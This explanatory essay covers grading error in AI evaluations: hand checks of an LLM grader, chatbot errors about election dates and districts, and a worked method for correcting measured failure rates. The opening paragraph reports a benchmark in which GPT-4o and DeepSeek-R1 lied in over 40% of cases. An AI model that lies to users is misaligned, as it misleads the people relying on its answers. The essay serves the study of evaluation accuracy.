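Ren and colleagues checked the language-model steps by labelling 150 examples by hand. The final verdicts based on those labels matched the automated ones in 86.4% of cases. An error rate of roughly one in seven is large compared with the gaps between some models, such as GPT-4o, which lied in 44.5% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1, which lied in 42.9%. The check doesn't separate numeric facts from yes-or-no ones, and the paper doesn't report whether the errors mostly added lies or missed them.

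### Dates and places in election answers

Before the US midterm elections, McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR on a test of seven chatbots and search tools that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned from the firm Dewey Digital. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of the answers about how to vote in an October sample contained a wrong or outdated fact. In 5.9% of the answers, the error was serious enough that a voter might miss a deadline or turn up on the wrong day.

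Gardner doesn't state whether people or a language model marked the answers. Dewey Digital developed its own software for the project, which collected more than 150,000 answers, far too many to mark by hand. But the error rates come from a smaller sample, which people could have read. The nonprofit promised to publish the full methodology with its final report. Readers can't correct the figures for grading errors until they know the method.

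A distance measure would treat a date that is too late and one that is too early by the same amount as equal errors, but their consequences can differ. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) repeats an example from the NPR story in which Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. A voter who relied on such an answer could miss the deadline. If the dates had been too early by the same amount, the voter would still have registered in time.

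Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three voting questions, and ChatGPT to one in ten. Anthropic objected that the test had used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that answers from the web version were comparable. Even perfect grading would not settle this dispute, because it is about which answers the researchers collected.

In an earlier test, Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024), expert testers rated the answers, and a majority of them judged about half to be inaccurate. People can consider whether an error would mislead a voter, but they also need to know the correct date, and they can't read hundreds of thousands of answers.

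Election answers also depend on places. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, had six chatbots write more than 3,000 guides for addresses across the United States. The chatbots failed to name the address's congressional district 48% of the time. Every address lies in exactly one district, so a program can look up the district and compare its state and number with those in the guide. It should require an exact match, even for addresses near a boundary, because a state's 4th and 5th districts elect different people.

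### Correcting a measured failure rate

If a grader makes mistakes, the failure rate it reports differs from the true one. Let f be the true share of wrong answers, α the false-accept rate (the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts) and β the false-reject rate (the share of right answers that it rejects). The measured failure rate is:

m = f(1 − α) + (1 − f)β

Suppose a medical safety test asks a model for 1,000 drug doses, and the grader accepts 20% of the wrong doses and rejects 2% of the right ones. These rates are invented but close to real ones. The GPT-5.2 evaluator missed 21% of changed numbers, and SimpleQA's grader rejected 1.6% of right answers.

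| True failure rate | Wrong doses rejected | Right doses rejected | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 2% | 16 | 20 | 3.6% |
| 10% | 80 | 18 | 9.8% |
| 40% | 320 | 12 | 33.2% |

When 10% of the model's doses are wrong, the grader's two kinds of error nearly cancel out, although it has accepted 20 wrong doses. When 2% are wrong, more than half of the doses it rejects are right. A developer who cut the true error rate from 10% to 2% would have made the model five times safer on this test, but the measured rate would fall by less than a factor of three.

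Someone who knows α and β can solve the equation for f:

f = (m − β) / (1 − α − β)

With a measured rate of 33.2%, the formula gives (0.332 − 0.02) / 0.78 = 0.40, which is the true rate. If the measured rate is lower than β, the result is negative. This can happen by chance, or because the grader has a lower false rejection rate on this test than on the test used to measure β.

It is safer to label a sample of answers from the test itself. In the last row of the table, the grader rejected 332 doses and accepted 668. Suppose a pharmacist reads 100 from each group at random, and finds that 96 of the rejected doses and 12 of the accepted ones are really wrong. The corrected failure rate is:

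0.332 × 0.96 + 0.668 × 0.12 = 0.399

The estimated failure rate rises from 33.2% to 39.9%. With samples of this size, the hand labels give a margin of error of between four and five percentage points. Nearly all of it comes from the accepted doses, so reading more of those would improve the estimate most. Reading only the rejected answers, as Wei and colleagues did with their third annotator, would be a mistake because it can only lower the estimate.

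The correction matters most when failures are rare. The election test flagged 5.9% of answers as potentially misleading to voters. If the grading wrongly flagged 2% of harmless answers but caught every misleading one, the true rate would be 4.0%. If it flagged no harmless answers but missed 20% of the misleading ones, the true rate would be 7.4%.

Each model needs its own sample, because graders may make more mistakes on some styles of answer. Suppose two models each give the wrong dose in 10% of their answers, but one writes exact values and the other often writes ranges. If the grader rejects 1% of the first model's right answers and 6% of the second's, and accepts 20% of the wrong answers from both, the measured failure rates are 8.9% and 13.4%. Correcting both with the same α and β would still leave a gap between the models, even though their true failure rates are equal.

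The same applies to types of answer. If numbers make up 15% of the answers in a test, as in SimpleQA, a random sample of 100 accepted answers will contain about 15 numeric answers. Even if the grader had wrongly accepted one in ten of those, the sample would probably include only one or two mistakes, and about one sample in five would include none.
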